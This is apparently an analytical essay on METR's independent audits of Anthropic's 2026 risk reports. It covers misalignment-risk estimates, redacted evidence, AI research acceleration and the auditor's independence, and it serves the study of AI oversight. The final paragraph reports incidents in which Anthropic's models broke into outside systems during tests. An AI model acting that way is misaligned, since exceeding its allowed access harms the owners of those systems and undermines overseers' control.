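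METR also published an updated review that took into account a correction Anthropic had promised, which would make clear that one employee had not answered. METR no longer had any complaints about how the company presented its evidence, but the evidence was as weak as before.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto.

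An auditor can make its own risk estimate instead of relying on a company's argument. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. This makes companies easier to compare, but it does not by itself show whether each company's own analysis is good. A regulator might want both an independent estimate and a review of the company's analysis, and should keep the results separate.

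### Agreement that depends on weak models

Anthropic published its next risk report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this estimate in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that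 its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

Two people can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about most of the argument. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe at 2%, the chance that a capable model would try at 10%, and the chance that safeguards would then fail at 10%. The risk is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

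An auditor accepts the first figure but thinks the evidence for the other two is so poor that each could as well be 50%. The auditor's estimate is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The developer and the auditor might both call this risk low. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the developer's estimate rises to 0.5% and the auditor's to 12.5%, and they will no longer agree.

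The figures are invented, but METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic has the same weakness. That reason will stop applying once models are capable enough, which could happen within a few reports at the present pace. Readers who remember only that METR agreed in October may be surprised when it stops agreeing, even though Anthropic's analysis has not got worse.

The October review also shows why auditors need to see what a company withholds. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the August report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who carefully audited only the public version would have been too optimistic about it. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

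METR's review appeared more than nine weeks after the report. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a review that takes this long may arrive shortly before the next report. METR has also reviewed only some sections. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards had a gap that the company had failed to notice for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the sections on these weapons in the February report, so its agreement with another part of that report was no evidence about those sections.

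### Public and private accounts of faster research

METR had much better access for its November 2026 work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews. They studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

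The main question was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Under the company's policy, a model can count as "highly capable" if the pace of progress doubles. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

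METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it obscured how close the company might be to its own threshold. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had a similar complaint about that study's summary.

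Anthropic gave METR the private version knowing that METR could compare the two, so the difference does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But a developer near a threshold has a reason to describe its estimate as below the threshold, and only a reader with access to both versions could have noticed the difference. Of all METR's findings, this one best supports the idea that an audit can keep a developer honest about the numbers it publishes.

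METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the details behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

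Even after eleven weeks inside the company, the auditors could not say with confidence whether the pace had doubled. Accountants have the same difficulty when their range of uncertainty is wider than a material error. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The finding also made METR's May objection look more important. METR had warned that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and by November it believed something like this was happening. In this case, later events provided a partial test of an auditor's criticism, though not of the estimate of catastrophic risk.

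Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Anthropic concludes that it has, it will have to get outside review of a significantly redacted risk report. It was already getting such reviews voluntarily, so the immediate change might be small. The requirement would matter more if Anthropic later wanted to stop.

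Readers of the November assessment could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

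Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help competitors and might increase the risk under review. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

A second auditor could help by examining the same private evidence and reaching a conclusion before seeing METR's. Graders of intelligence reports were much more reliable in groups of three than alone, and the same might be true of auditors. Anthropic's policy allows several reviewers but also lets the company give each a different section, so every section could still get only one opinion.

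### Public evidence or private access

In September 2026, Cotra called for public evidence. She accepted that outside scientists might have to trust investigators not to lie, but did not want them to rely on the investigators' interpretation. One reason she gave for making evidence public was that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods largely from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult. Another was that outside scientists stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain less than a company's employees do from faster progress, so they may want a different balance between safety and speed.

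Her argument about auditors is the most relevant to the substitution claim. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job, and a company could choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Publishing the evidence and methods would let other experts find the evaluator's mistakes, which would partly make up for the lack of outcomes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses the problem that some of the relevant information would help malicious users or competitors. The company's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic hopes to close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems.

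In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The EconoTimes article also quotes a policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face on the need for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

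Removing the veto is an improvement, which METR had said in May that it wanted. Anthropic can no longer let the public see only the reviews it likes. But the November assessment shows how much a company can withhold through redaction alone. The two approaches are compatible when the evidence is harmless, and METR could not have discovered the difference between the public and private reports without access. They conflict when the most informative evidence is also the most sensitive, and for now Anthropic largely decides what the public sees in those cases.

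### METR's independence and authority

Critics doubt that METR is the right organization to have this access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

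Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Part of its funding came through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits this is impossible to prove. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, used to run Coefficient Giving, which also funded the organization that METR split off from.

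Anthropic's policy would rule out only some of these connections. It bars relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building. It also excludes reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but a reviewer could still depend on them considerably. The reforms in Gujarat went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the polluting plants.

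METR's published opinions are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It found one report's argument inadequate, called another far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and criticized a public statement on a sensitive subject. An auditor that wanted to please its client would probably have avoided all three criticisms.

The reviewer also agreed each time that the risk was low, but this is weak evidence of leniency. Suppose an independent reviewer would agree with such estimates 90% of the time and a compliant one always would. Five agreements would then be only about 1.7 times (1/0.9⁵) as likely from the compliant reviewer. The real ratio is probably lower, because the five reviews came from the same reviewer and covered similar models, so they are not independent.

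Gyges is more persuasive about staffing. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work, which was enough to study one question in depth but would not be enough to examine every part of a 186-page report. The six embedded evaluators will be able to do more but will still have to choose what to examine.

The most basic objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its regulator, and METR cannot fine the company or stop a release. Under the condition for deterring misreports, METR's access raises the chance of detection, but the penalty is mostly bad publicity. That may hurt a company seeking investors more than a small fine would, but it depends on METR being able to describe what it found.

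Even without authority, an auditor can cause a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 records for such incidents but had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.
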